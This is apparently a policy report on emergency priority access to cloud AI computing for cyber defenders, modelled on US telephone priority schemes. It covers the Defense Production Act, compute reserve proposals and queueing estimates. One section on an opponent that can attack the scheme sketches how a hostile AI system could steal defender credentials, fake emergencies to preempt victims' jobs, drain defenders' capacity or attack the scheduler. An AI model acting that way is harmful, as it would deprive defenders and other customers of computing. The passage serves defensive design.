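On 21 March 2020, as offices and schools closed because of COVID-19, Microsoft (2020) told customers that if any region of its cloud ran short of capacity, it would give top priority for new capacity to first responders, health and emergency management services, and critical government infrastructure. It said it would also keep the core functions of Teams, its program for meetings and messages, available to remote workers.

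Teams users did not fit well with the others because there were tens of millions of them, they were using Microsoft's own product, and their growing numbers were a major cause of the capacity shortage. But some of their work was urgent. One hospital network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey used Teams for more than 75,000 patient visits in about five weeks.

A week later, Microsoft said it had restricted its free offers and limited how much of certain resources new subscribers could use. New subscribers could ask for more, and if Microsoft couldn't grant the request immediately, it suggested that they try a less crowded region. It also reduced video resolution in Teams and had the program check less often who was online or typing. These changes to Teams were a form of degradation, and Microsoft said they had little effect on users.

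Microsoft most closely monitored a list of emergency uses, including police and ambulance dispatch, medical supply systems and health records. Monitoring would help Microsoft notice a failure sooner, but it doesn't reserve machines for those uses.

According to Microsoft's *Update #3* (2020), the limits did not apply to existing customers, because each already had a quota that Microsoft kept supplying. On 23 April the company was still working through a backlog of requests for larger quotas and expected to need a few more weeks in almost all regions. An organisation that had signed up before the pandemic therefore had much more secure access than one that signed up during it, unless Microsoft recognised the newcomer as an emergency user.

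It is hard to tell how much the priority list helped. Microsoft reported no significant disruptions, but in seven regions, customers trying to start some types of machine succeeded less often than the usual 99.99 percent of the time. It said the majority of attempts still worked but didn't give the exact share. It also didn't give separate figures for emergency users, and the published record on priority telephone calls has the same gap.

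Microsoft cited no law or government order for these priorities. It was allocating its own machines, and because cloud computing is not common carriage, it did not need the legal protection that telephone companies wanted before favouring anyone. For the same reason, it could have changed the list at any time.

### The AI Action Plan and its sequel

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Defense Department to prioritise agreements with private companies that would give the department priority access to computing in a national emergency, according to Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025).

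The plan is a list of recommendations, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* notes that it is not formally binding. The department would get priority access only once cloud companies signed agreements to provide it. Defense One (2025) overstated the plan's effect when it reported that the plan "grants" the department this access.

Those agreements would need a clearer trigger than the plan provides. The plan refers to a "national emergency", but its stated purpose is to prepare the department for "a significant conflict". Presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies that remain in force, many of them to support economic sanctions, and a cloud company would be unlikely to agree to give the department priority over other customers during all of them. The recommendation is also much narrower than telephone priority, because it covers only the Defense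 Department and not hospitals, power companies or state governments.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also notes that many startups and academics can't afford the long-term contracts that the biggest cloud companies often require for large-scale computing. It recommends developing a financial market for computing, like the spot and forward markets for commodities. In a forward market, a buyer agrees on a price now for delivery later, so a hospital group or a utility could use one to secure computing for an emergency without the government's help. However, it would have to choose the delivery date in advance, without knowing when the emergency would happen.

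Congress has since changed some rules on military cloud use. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 sets mandatory timelines for officials who approve the security of cloud-hosted systems, and it revises the department's roadmap for high-performance computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Another section, described in GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, bars citizens of certain foreign countries from the department's cloud resources. Quicker approvals could save time in a crisis, but none of these sections gives the department priority over a cloud company's other customers.

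The Pentagon's next large cloud contract would be an obvious place to require priority access. The Defense Information Systems Agency runs the current $9 billion arrangement with the four largest cloud companies and plans to open the next contract to more suppliers, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). More suppliers would give the department more places to look for available machines, but it would have to agree on emergency terms with each one.

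The department also wants to own far more computing. It has asked for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for the AI Arsenal, a network of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres, according to DefenseScoop. If it owned enough computers, it would not need priority on anyone else's, but it would have to pay for them even in years without an emergency.

A dispute over permitted uses can cut off access to AI even when computing is available. In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first on the military's classified networks. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon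 had found an adequate replacement. A priority agreement that left permitted uses vague could fail in the same way.

### The Defense Production Act

The president can already put government orders ahead of commercial ones under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government give a priority rating to a contract it considers necessary for national defence. A company must normally accept a rated order and, if necessary to deliver it on time, schedule it ahead of unrated ones. The two ratings are DO and DX, and DX orders take precedence over DO orders. The act also shields companies from damages when complying with it makes them break other contracts, which serves much the same purpose as the FCC's assurances to telephone companies.

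The act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so the government could probably rate a contract for cloud computing. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which might allow the government to rate a contract for work on behalf of a power company. The company could not rate its own order without the government's authorisation.

Priority ratings suit manufacturing better than cloud computing. A manufacturer can meet a rated order by moving it up the production schedule, which makes other customers wait longer. A cloud company with no free machines might have to end jobs that other customers were already running, and a rating doesn't determine whose job should end first or how much warning that customer should get. A rating also has to be attached to an order, so officials would need to know which machines they wanted and have people ready to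 use them. The government would therefore benefit from arranging these details in advance, even if it could compel a company to cooperate.

President Trump used the act in April 2026 to address a different constraint on AI, the supply of electricity. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that he issued two determinations, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure. The grid determination relies on section 303, which lets the government pay companies to expand production. It could eventually provide more electricity for data centres, but it doesn't change which customers can use those data centres.

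### Proposals for a computing reserve

Several proposals borrow from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a program in which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies. The airlines keep flying their ordinary routes until the military calls for the planes, and in return they get access to government business in peacetime.

The earliest proposal, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021), was mainly civilian. It described a computing reserve that the country could call on in a crisis, an idea that came from a consortium that had shared computing for COVID-19 research. OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-Level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint* reproduces its list of uses, which includes earthquakes, wildfires, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble. Government, universities,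 nonprofits and companies would supply experts, software and data as well as machines. That seems wise, because an agency that suddenly received thousands of GPUs might have nobody who knew how to use them.

The newer proposals are military. Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University, argued for one in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an article for The Hill that QOSHE reposted. Carroll wrote that armed forces may need to retrain AI models quickly as a war changes, often with thousands of GPUs. Buying enough GPUs for the worst case would leave expensive machines idle between crises and add to demand for scarce chips. Companies put an estimated $320 billion into AI hardware in 2025.

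Current rules require classified work to run in dedicated facilities under government control, and commercial data centres may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. An agreement giving the military first claim on a commercial data centre would therefore be useless for classified work unless the rules changed. Carroll suggested relying on software in an emergency to control who can see the data and ensure that none of it remains there afterwards. Carroll accepted that such software isn't foolproof but thought the risk might be worth taking if it cut retraining from weeks to days.

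The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a policy group, proposed dealing with security earlier. Its Strategic Compute Reserve would negotiate access to commercial data centres, then secure and certify them in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in a war. This is the better plan if it is affordable, because nobody would have to judge a new security system in the middle of a war. But the companies would have to do a lot of work for an emergency that might never happen, and they would presumably want to be paid for it.

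As evidence of need, the group cited the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, when daily token use on a military targeting system rose by 4,425 percent and peaked at 20 billion. If the rise was measured to that peak, use started at about 440 million tokens a day. The increase shows that military demand can grow suddenly, but not that the forces ran out of computing, and a smaller reserve might have been enough.

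Much of the work of defending a hospital or a water company isn't classified, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle there. The military proposals don't cover those organisations, but the 2021 blueprint was designed for civilian emergencies.

In a letter to congressional leaders in May, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), instead likened "strategic compute" to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's stock of oil. He asked for a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff under government control. His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the government already had when OpenAI's o3 model became available to run on it. OpenAI would gain from this, since a government with more computing could buy more use of its models. The comparison is also limited because chips, unlike oil, become outdated within a few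 years. Lehane acknowledged differences and asked for computing that the government could refresh.

### Enrolling defenders for access to models

AI companies have moved faster to decide who may use their strongest models. Lehane described OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which provides its most advanced cybersecurity models to organisations with verified responsibility for cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Like GETS, these programmes establish who is eligible before an emergency.

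Programs that give defenders permission to use a model solve only part of the problem, because the servers may still be too busy to run it. A defender in that position is like a GETS user who has a PIN but no priority on the network. In its letter, OpenAI treats access and computing capacity as separate needs, asking for both the models and "the secure compute needed to run" them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company's Priority Tier does not support Claude Mythos Preview, so a Glasswing member could not have used that tier to move its requests ahead of other customers', though it might have negotiated a private arrangement.

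### What is binding today

The firmest commitments are ordinary purchases. A customer with an AWS reservation has a contract for particular machines, and customers who still hold Anthropic's Priority Tier are entitled to it until their terms end. Defenders can buy whatever the companies still sell, on the same terms as any other customer.

The Defense Production Act can bind a company that has made no prior commitment, but only after the government places a rated order. The sections of the 2026 defence act described above mostly regulate the Defense Department and its cloud systems.

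Microsoft's 2020 list was voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic choose which defenders may use their restricted models. The AI Action Plan's recommendation, the 2021 blueprint and the proposals for a reserve do not require any company to supply machines.

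## Which features of telephone priority would work for AI computing

A cloud company could copy most of the rules of telephone priority, and a few should work better on a cloud. The main exception is the queue, which suits telephones because calls end within minutes, while an AI job can occupy its machines for weeks. Defenders might also want a far larger share of a cloud than officials need of a telephone network, and a hostile AI system could attack the priority scheme itself. Nobody appears to have tried defensive priority in an emergency, so any forecast of how it would perform must be inferred from telephones and from how clouds work now.

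### Enrolling defenders and recognising them

A new GETS subscriber needs only a PIN, but a defender using a cloud provider needs an account with high enough limits, software that runs on the provider's machines, and permission to move its data there. Enrolling in advance is therefore more important for computing than for telephones.

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, set up without advance preparation, gave pandemic researchers time on its members' computers from March 2020. According to the National Science and Technology Council, it had a working procedure within a week, partly because it could reuse the National Science Foundation's system for reviewing proposals. That was quick for research, but an attack that spreads in hours would require a faster response. The council concluded that agreements negotiated beforehand were critical. NITRD, the federal programme that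 coordinates computing research, now describes a pilot office for a national computing reserve, whose goals include pre-approved access.

A priority scheme also needs people to recruit defenders. The National Communications System told GAO that the regional coordinators it began sending out in 2005 were a key reason enrolment grew. It also worked with regulators to put GETS cards in every nuclear facility. A computing scheme could enrol sites in the same way, starting with power and water companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes a pilot that gives some public-sector and water-system defenders training and access to OpenAI's tools. The pilot would help them use AI computing in a crisis, but it doesn't guarantee them any capacity.

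Recognising a priority user should be easier on a cloud. A GETS marking has to stay intact across several companies' switches, whereas one cloud company usually controls everything from the customer's login to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. The exception is when an AI company runs its models on rented machines, because a hospital might have priority with the AI company, which could be an ordinary customer of the cloud company. A cloud scheme would therefore need TSP's rule that companies pass priority on to their subcontractors.

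### Ranking jobs rather than people

WPS ranks people, which works because a governor's call and a paramedic's call each take about the same capacity. On a cloud, one job might need eight accelerators (chips for AI work, such as GPUs) and another 8,000, and a person's rank doesn't show how many a job needs or how soon it needs them.

TSP is a better model because it ranks circuits by their purpose. The FCC also considers how quickly an interruption would do serious harm, which is a few minutes for the top subcategory and from a few minutes to a day for the others. The same test could separate a job that is blocking an attack in progress from one that is looking for weaknesses to fix next week.

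TSP users may also rank their own circuits within a priority level, although telephone companies don't have to follow that ranking. This option would be more useful on a cloud, because a defender who asked for 2,000 accelerators and got 500 would need to have decided which jobs to run first.

### Protecting other customers and ending priority

A cloud company's other customers need at least as much protection as ordinary mobile callers, who are meant to keep three-quarters of the channels. A caller who fails to get through can redial, but a payment system that loses its machines stays down until it gets them back, and some cloud customers may be hospitals or emergency services. A scheme would therefore need to limit the defenders' share and list the uses that nobody may interrupt, much as the FCC protects 911 calls from preemption.

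Defenders should also have to request computing through the ordinary process before they use priority. A TSP user who needs an Essential circuit by a certain date normally invokes installation priority only if the telephone company can't meet that date through its usual process. If a cloud provider applied the same rule, defenders wouldn't displace other customers while the provider still had free machines.

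Automatic expiry is more important for computing than for calls. Hanging up frees a call's channel, but a machine can stay assigned to a customer who has stopped using it. TSP's 30-day limit on emergency priority suits a circuit that may take days to install. For accelerators, a limit of a day or two seems more sensible, renewable if the defender can show that the machines are busy. Eligibility should expire too, since former heads of federal agencies continued to have working GETS or WPS accounts until auditors noticed.

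### Keeping the scheduler running

Telephone companies put their own control circuits ahead of every customer's, including the president's. This rule would also suit clouds, because a provider whose scheduler has failed can't move defenders onto any machines. The FCC's definition of control circuits includes "control plane services", and cloud engineers also use "control plane" for the systems that manage their machines. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) lists the platforms that oversee AI training and use among a cloud's basic computing services.

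A provider would have to protect the scheduler, the login system and the storage that holds defenders' software. It should also check whether any of these run on another company's cloud, where they, like a leased control circuit under TSP, might get no special protection.

### Legal protection and regular use

Cloud companies don't need an exemption from common-carrier law. Their main risk is that a customer whose job they end will claim breach of contract. The Defense Production Act would protect them only while they were complying with the Act, so a clause in every customer's contract allowing interruption in a defined emergency would be more dependable. TSP doesn't need such a clause because the FCC's rules let telephone companies take over a circuit without the customer's consent.

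Telephone companies use the TSP rules every day, but the military rarely activates the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Its activation for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021 was only the third in about 70 years, according to Federal Times' *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites* (2023). The military requested 18 aircraft from six airlines, and commercial airliners flew more than 420 flights in support. Such a rarely used scheme could work partly because airlines fly every day anyway.

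Clouds have a similar advantage. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that high-priority jobs already take GPUs from running jobs in shared clusters, and cites a 24-hour record from AWS with 127 preemptions. Providers would therefore use their part of a scheme regularly, but defenders would not. The National Science and Technology Council recommended at least one exercise a year for its proposed reserve. IDA, a research institute, describes a tabletop exercise in 2024 that applied the consortium's approach to other disasters. A tabletop exercise can expose confusion about who decides, but it can't show whether defenders would get the machines. It would be better for defenders to claim a few real machines every month and run their software on them.

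### Why a queue could take days

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators, all in use, and defenders need 2,000. The provider gives them one of every four accelerators that come free, as mobile companies do with channels for priority callers. If ordinary jobs last 10 hours on average, about 10,000 accelerators come free each hour and defenders get 2,500 of them. They have their 2,000 in about 48 minutes. The wait grows in proportion to the length of the jobs:

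| Average job | Accelerators freed per hour | Defenders' quarter | Time to gather 2,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 hours | 10,000 | 2,500 | 48 minutes |
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 250 | 8 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 100 | 25 | 80 hours |

A 1,000-hour job lasts about six weeks, which is realistic because training a large model takes from several days to several months. The FCC chose the WPS levels mainly to meet needs in the first 24 to 72 hours after an event. With an 80-hour wait, defenders would still be waiting when that period ended. Even if they got every accelerator that came free, they would wait 20 hours.

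Real clouds run a mixture of short and long jobs, so the average job length can be misleading. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied a cluster of 800 GPUs in Japan while a single project was using it. Most jobs finished within tens of minutes. Jobs on four machines or fewer made up 86.4 percent of all jobs but used only 4.6 percent of the GPU time, while the 3.3 percent of jobs on 17 or more machines used 73.3 percent. Among jobs on 17 to 32 machines, 13.6 percent ran for more than a week.

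A few short jobs would help defenders who need only a small number of accelerators. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 accelerators run one-hour jobs, the rest run 1,000-hour jobs, and the public's share of freed accelerators goes back to the same kinds of job. Defenders would then gather 2,000 accelerators in about two hours. Gathering 10,000 would take about nine days, because defenders would soon use up the accelerators that run short jobs. The first accelerators would also come from scattered machines. That is acceptable for running many separate copies of a model, but less so for training one large model, which needs fast links between machines.

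The provider might not be able to tell defenders how long they would wait. In the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5 percent of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that people commonly set a high limit on a training run and end it once the model stops improving, so a job's scheduled end is a poor guide to when its machines will be free.

To meet a large or urgent need, a cloud scheme would have to preempt running jobs or hold capacity in reserve. Preemption is feasible because training jobs can save their progress at intervals and resume later, although restarting can be unreliable. In Lablup's study of a 504-GPU cluster, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts succeeded, and attempts were typically 11 minutes apart.

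A reserve avoids this disruption but costs more. The National Science and Technology Council estimated that agencies would need 20 percent more computing capacity than usual to be ready for emergencies. Between emergencies, they could use the extra machines for their own work. A sensible combination would be to keep a small reserve running only interruptible jobs, so that defenders could have it within minutes, and to preempt other customers if the reserve ran out.

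### How large a share defenders could take

Priority calls are a tiny part of telephone traffic. GAO reported in 2009 that Americans made more than 2 billion calls a day. Users attempted 19,071 GETS calls during the whole response to the September 2001 attacks, or about one for every 100,000 calls made in a single day at that rate. The share was certainly higher in lower Manhattan, but officials could still have priority without displacing many other callers.

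Defenders might need a much larger part of a cloud. A request for 2,000 accelerators is only 2 percent of the fleet in the example, but a request for 40,000 is 40 percent. If defenders may hold no more than a quarter of the fleet, they can get only 25,000 of the 40,000, however long they wait. Getting those 25,000 through the queue would take about 12 hours if jobs last 10 hours, and about 48 days if jobs last 1,000 hours.

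The one-in-four rule would not enforce that limit by itself. On a mobile network, officials' calls last about as long as other people's, so giving officials a quarter of the freed channels leaves them with roughly a quarter of the channels in use. Defenders might keep their accelerators for weeks, much longer than ordinary jobs would. If ordinary jobs lasted 10 hours and defenders kept requesting accelerators without returning any, they would hold half the fleet after about 28 hours. The agreement should therefore limit how many accelerators defenders hold at one time as well as how quickly they receive them.

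Two providers of the same size could meet the request for 40,000 by supplying 20,000 each. This would work for separate copies of a model but probably not for a single training run. A computing agreement could also allow a higher limit in the worst emergencies, for example by setting different limits for peacetime, attack and recovery, the three periods that TSP uses. But if defenders needed 40 percent of every large cloud at once, no queueing rule could prevent serious harm to other customers, and the government would have to decide whether the defence was worth that harm.

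### An opponent that can attack the scheme

Unlike a storm that cuts telephone lines, a hostile AI system might try to steal a defender's credentials, and it would have more to gain than a telephone fraudster with a stolen PIN. GAO thought fraudulent GETS and WPS calls would do little harm, but an attacker who stole the right to use 2,000 accelerators would gain 48,000 accelerator-hours in a day and take the same amount from defenders or other customers.

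The attacker might also gain without using the machines. It could stage a false emergency to make the provider interrupt a chosen victim's jobs, perhaps those of a security company. It could use up the defenders' share with false requests just before a real attack. It could also attack the scheduler, which would stop everyone from getting machines. If the hostile system were running on the provider's own cloud, it might already be close to the scheduler, so defenders would be unwise to rely on a single provider.

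The telephone schemes tend to let people through. TSP's rules, for example, forbid delaying an emergency request to verify it. This is reasonable when a false request takes up a few hours of a crew's time or a few minutes on a channel, while a wrong refusal could lead to deaths. On a cloud, a wrong refusal could be just as harmful, but a false request could do far more damage than on a telephone network. If a cloud company copied GETS and let everyone in when its check broke down, an attacker might also disable the check to get in.

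The provider could handle this by matching the check to the size of the request. An enrolled defender might get 100 accelerators immediately and the other 1,900 after someone at the defender's organisation confirmed the request. In the example with 10-hour jobs, the first 100 would arrive in under three minutes. Gathering the full 2,000 takes 48 minutes, so a 15-minute check could run meanwhile without delaying anyone. Preemption might free the machines sooner, in which case the check could become the slowest step.

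That confirmation should not depend on the computer network under attack. The two sides could use a GETS or WPS call instead, but because AI can imitate voices, they would also need codes or physical keys exchanged at enrolment. If they could not reach each other, the provider could let the defender keep the first 100 accelerators and withhold the rest. That would slow a genuine defender but also limit what an attacker could gain by cutting the telephone lines.

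An article in War on the Rocks argues that qualified defenders should have "verified, logged, and auditable access" to the strongest cyber tools, with emergency enrolment during a major incident. Emergency enrolment would be the easiest part of a computing scheme to abuse, because the attacker could pose as a new victim. A cloud scheme could adapt TSP's sponsorship rule by requiring an existing member to vouch for each newcomer, and could limit newcomers to a few machines at first.

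### Objections to defensive priority

Some defenders could buy reserved capacity. This is the best choice for an organisation that knows what it will need, because a contract for particular machines is firmer than a place in a queue. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, 2,000 accelerators would cost about $53 million a year, which a large federal agency could afford. In the letter asking the government to secure "strategic compute", Lehane cited a news report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI.

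A town's water company couldn't pay nearly that much. Even the old WPS fees, which were far lower, kept some state and local agencies out of the scheme. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense* calls for tools, funding and practical help for defenders, especially critical infrastructure organisations with limited budgets. In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage proposes $2.4 billion of direct funding over three years to secure open-source code and critical infrastructure. The effort would also encourage AI companies to give cyber defenders free or cheap computing.

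Reservations would be inefficient even if subsidies made them affordable. If 50 organisations each reserved 2,000 accelerators, they would tie up the entire fleet in the example, even if only two or three of them came under attack at once. A shared right to priority would need far fewer machines, unless one AI system attacked all 50 together. The case for sharing depends on how many defenders would need machines at the same time, and storms and bombings are a poor guide to that number.

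Another objection is that officials could use emergency powers for ordinary purposes. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could use the Defense Production Act to buy GPUs for a public cloud ahead of other buyers, partly because AI research is useful for defence and renewable energy. This argument shows how broadly an administration might try to apply the act, though a public cloud may be a good idea. A defensive priority agreement should name the kinds of event that trigger it. The National Science and Technology Council also wanted a federal body separate from the reserve's managers to approve activation policies, which would make it harder for the managers to invent an emergency.

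Priority could also favour the companies that run it. When AT&T argued for keeping the rule that WPS users must request priority on each call, T-Mobile told the FCC that AT&T was seeking a competitive advantage. The conflict of interest could be worse on a cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and rent machines to competitors, so a provider deciding which job to end could pick a competitor's. Requiring providers to interrupt their own jobs first would remove much of the temptation. The agreement should also copy the FCC's rule against using information about priority circuits for competitive advantage, since a provider would learn which defenders were in trouble.

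The last objection is that providers would help anyway. The COVID-19 consortium is evidence for this, since it grew to 43 members, including companies, and supported more than 100 projects without formal partnership agreements. But the lack of agreements confined it to open research that scientists could publish, which the National Science and Technology Council considered inadequate for cybersecurity and for protecting critical infrastructure. The consortium also gave its staff a heavy workload and delayed other research. In its reply to the government's request for ideas, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that members of a reserve should have to accept any request their machines could meet.

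AI companies already help defenders voluntarily. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber important but limited in scope, and want the government to lead a larger effort. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends incentives for AI developers to prioritize strategic defenders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* supports a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release. Early access would let defenders fix weaknesses before an attack and so need less computing during one, but it would not provide that computing if cloud providers had no spare capacity when the attack came.

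Goodwill is also least reliable when helping is expensive. A provider can easily lend spare machines, but it is much harder to interrupt a paying customer, or its own most important training run, at the request of a water company it has never dealt with. An agreement made in advance would settle who bears that cost.

### Terms of a minimal agreement

A first agreement could be short. Each of these terms copies something that worked on the telephone network or repairs something that didn't:

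| Term | Reason from the telephone record |
|---|---|
| Defenders enrol and test their software before an emergency. | The programme handed out only 100 GETS cards on 11 September 2001, and most of the others went out after the third day. |
| The agreement names the events that trigger priority. | TSP ties emergency installation to a list of events, such as a disaster that the president has declared. |
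| The provider supplies a few machines at once and the rest after a check. | TSP forbids companies to delay emergency requests for verification, which is too risky for thousands of accelerators. |
| The provider delivers a stated number of machines within a stated time. | The FCC's word "promptly" doesn't tell a hospital when its circuit will be back. |
| Defenders may hold only a fixed share of the fleet. | The FCC's "reasonable amount" for the public has no number. |
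| The provider follows a published order for interrupting jobs and spares emergency services. | TSP has an order for taking over circuits, and WPS calls may not preempt 911 calls. |
| Priority ends on a set date unless the defender renews it. | Emergency TSP priority lasts 30 days, but some former officials kept their GETS or WPS accounts. |
| The scheduler and login systems come before all customers. | Telephone companies repair their own control circuits first. |
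| Customer contracts allow interruption, and the government pays for it. | Telephone companies wanted legal protection, and fees kept some agencies out of WPS. |
| The provider reports failed requests and the results for ordinary customers. | GETS and WPS rates leave out some failures and have no comparison with ordinary calls. |

The agreement also has to cover the service that defenders will use, which the California fire department's data plan failed to do in 2018. A defender with priority on rented machines could similarly find that its priority didn't cover a service it needed if its tools relied on a model from an AI company that had no priority.

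Even a well-written agreement would fail if the provider couldn't clear a group of machines quickly, if the payments didn't cover displaced customers' losses, or if the defenders' tools weren't ready to use thousands of accelerators. A small trial could test all three conditions. One provider with 100,000 accelerators could promise 2,000 of them, run interruptible jobs on those machines in the meantime, and hand them over without warning a few times a year.
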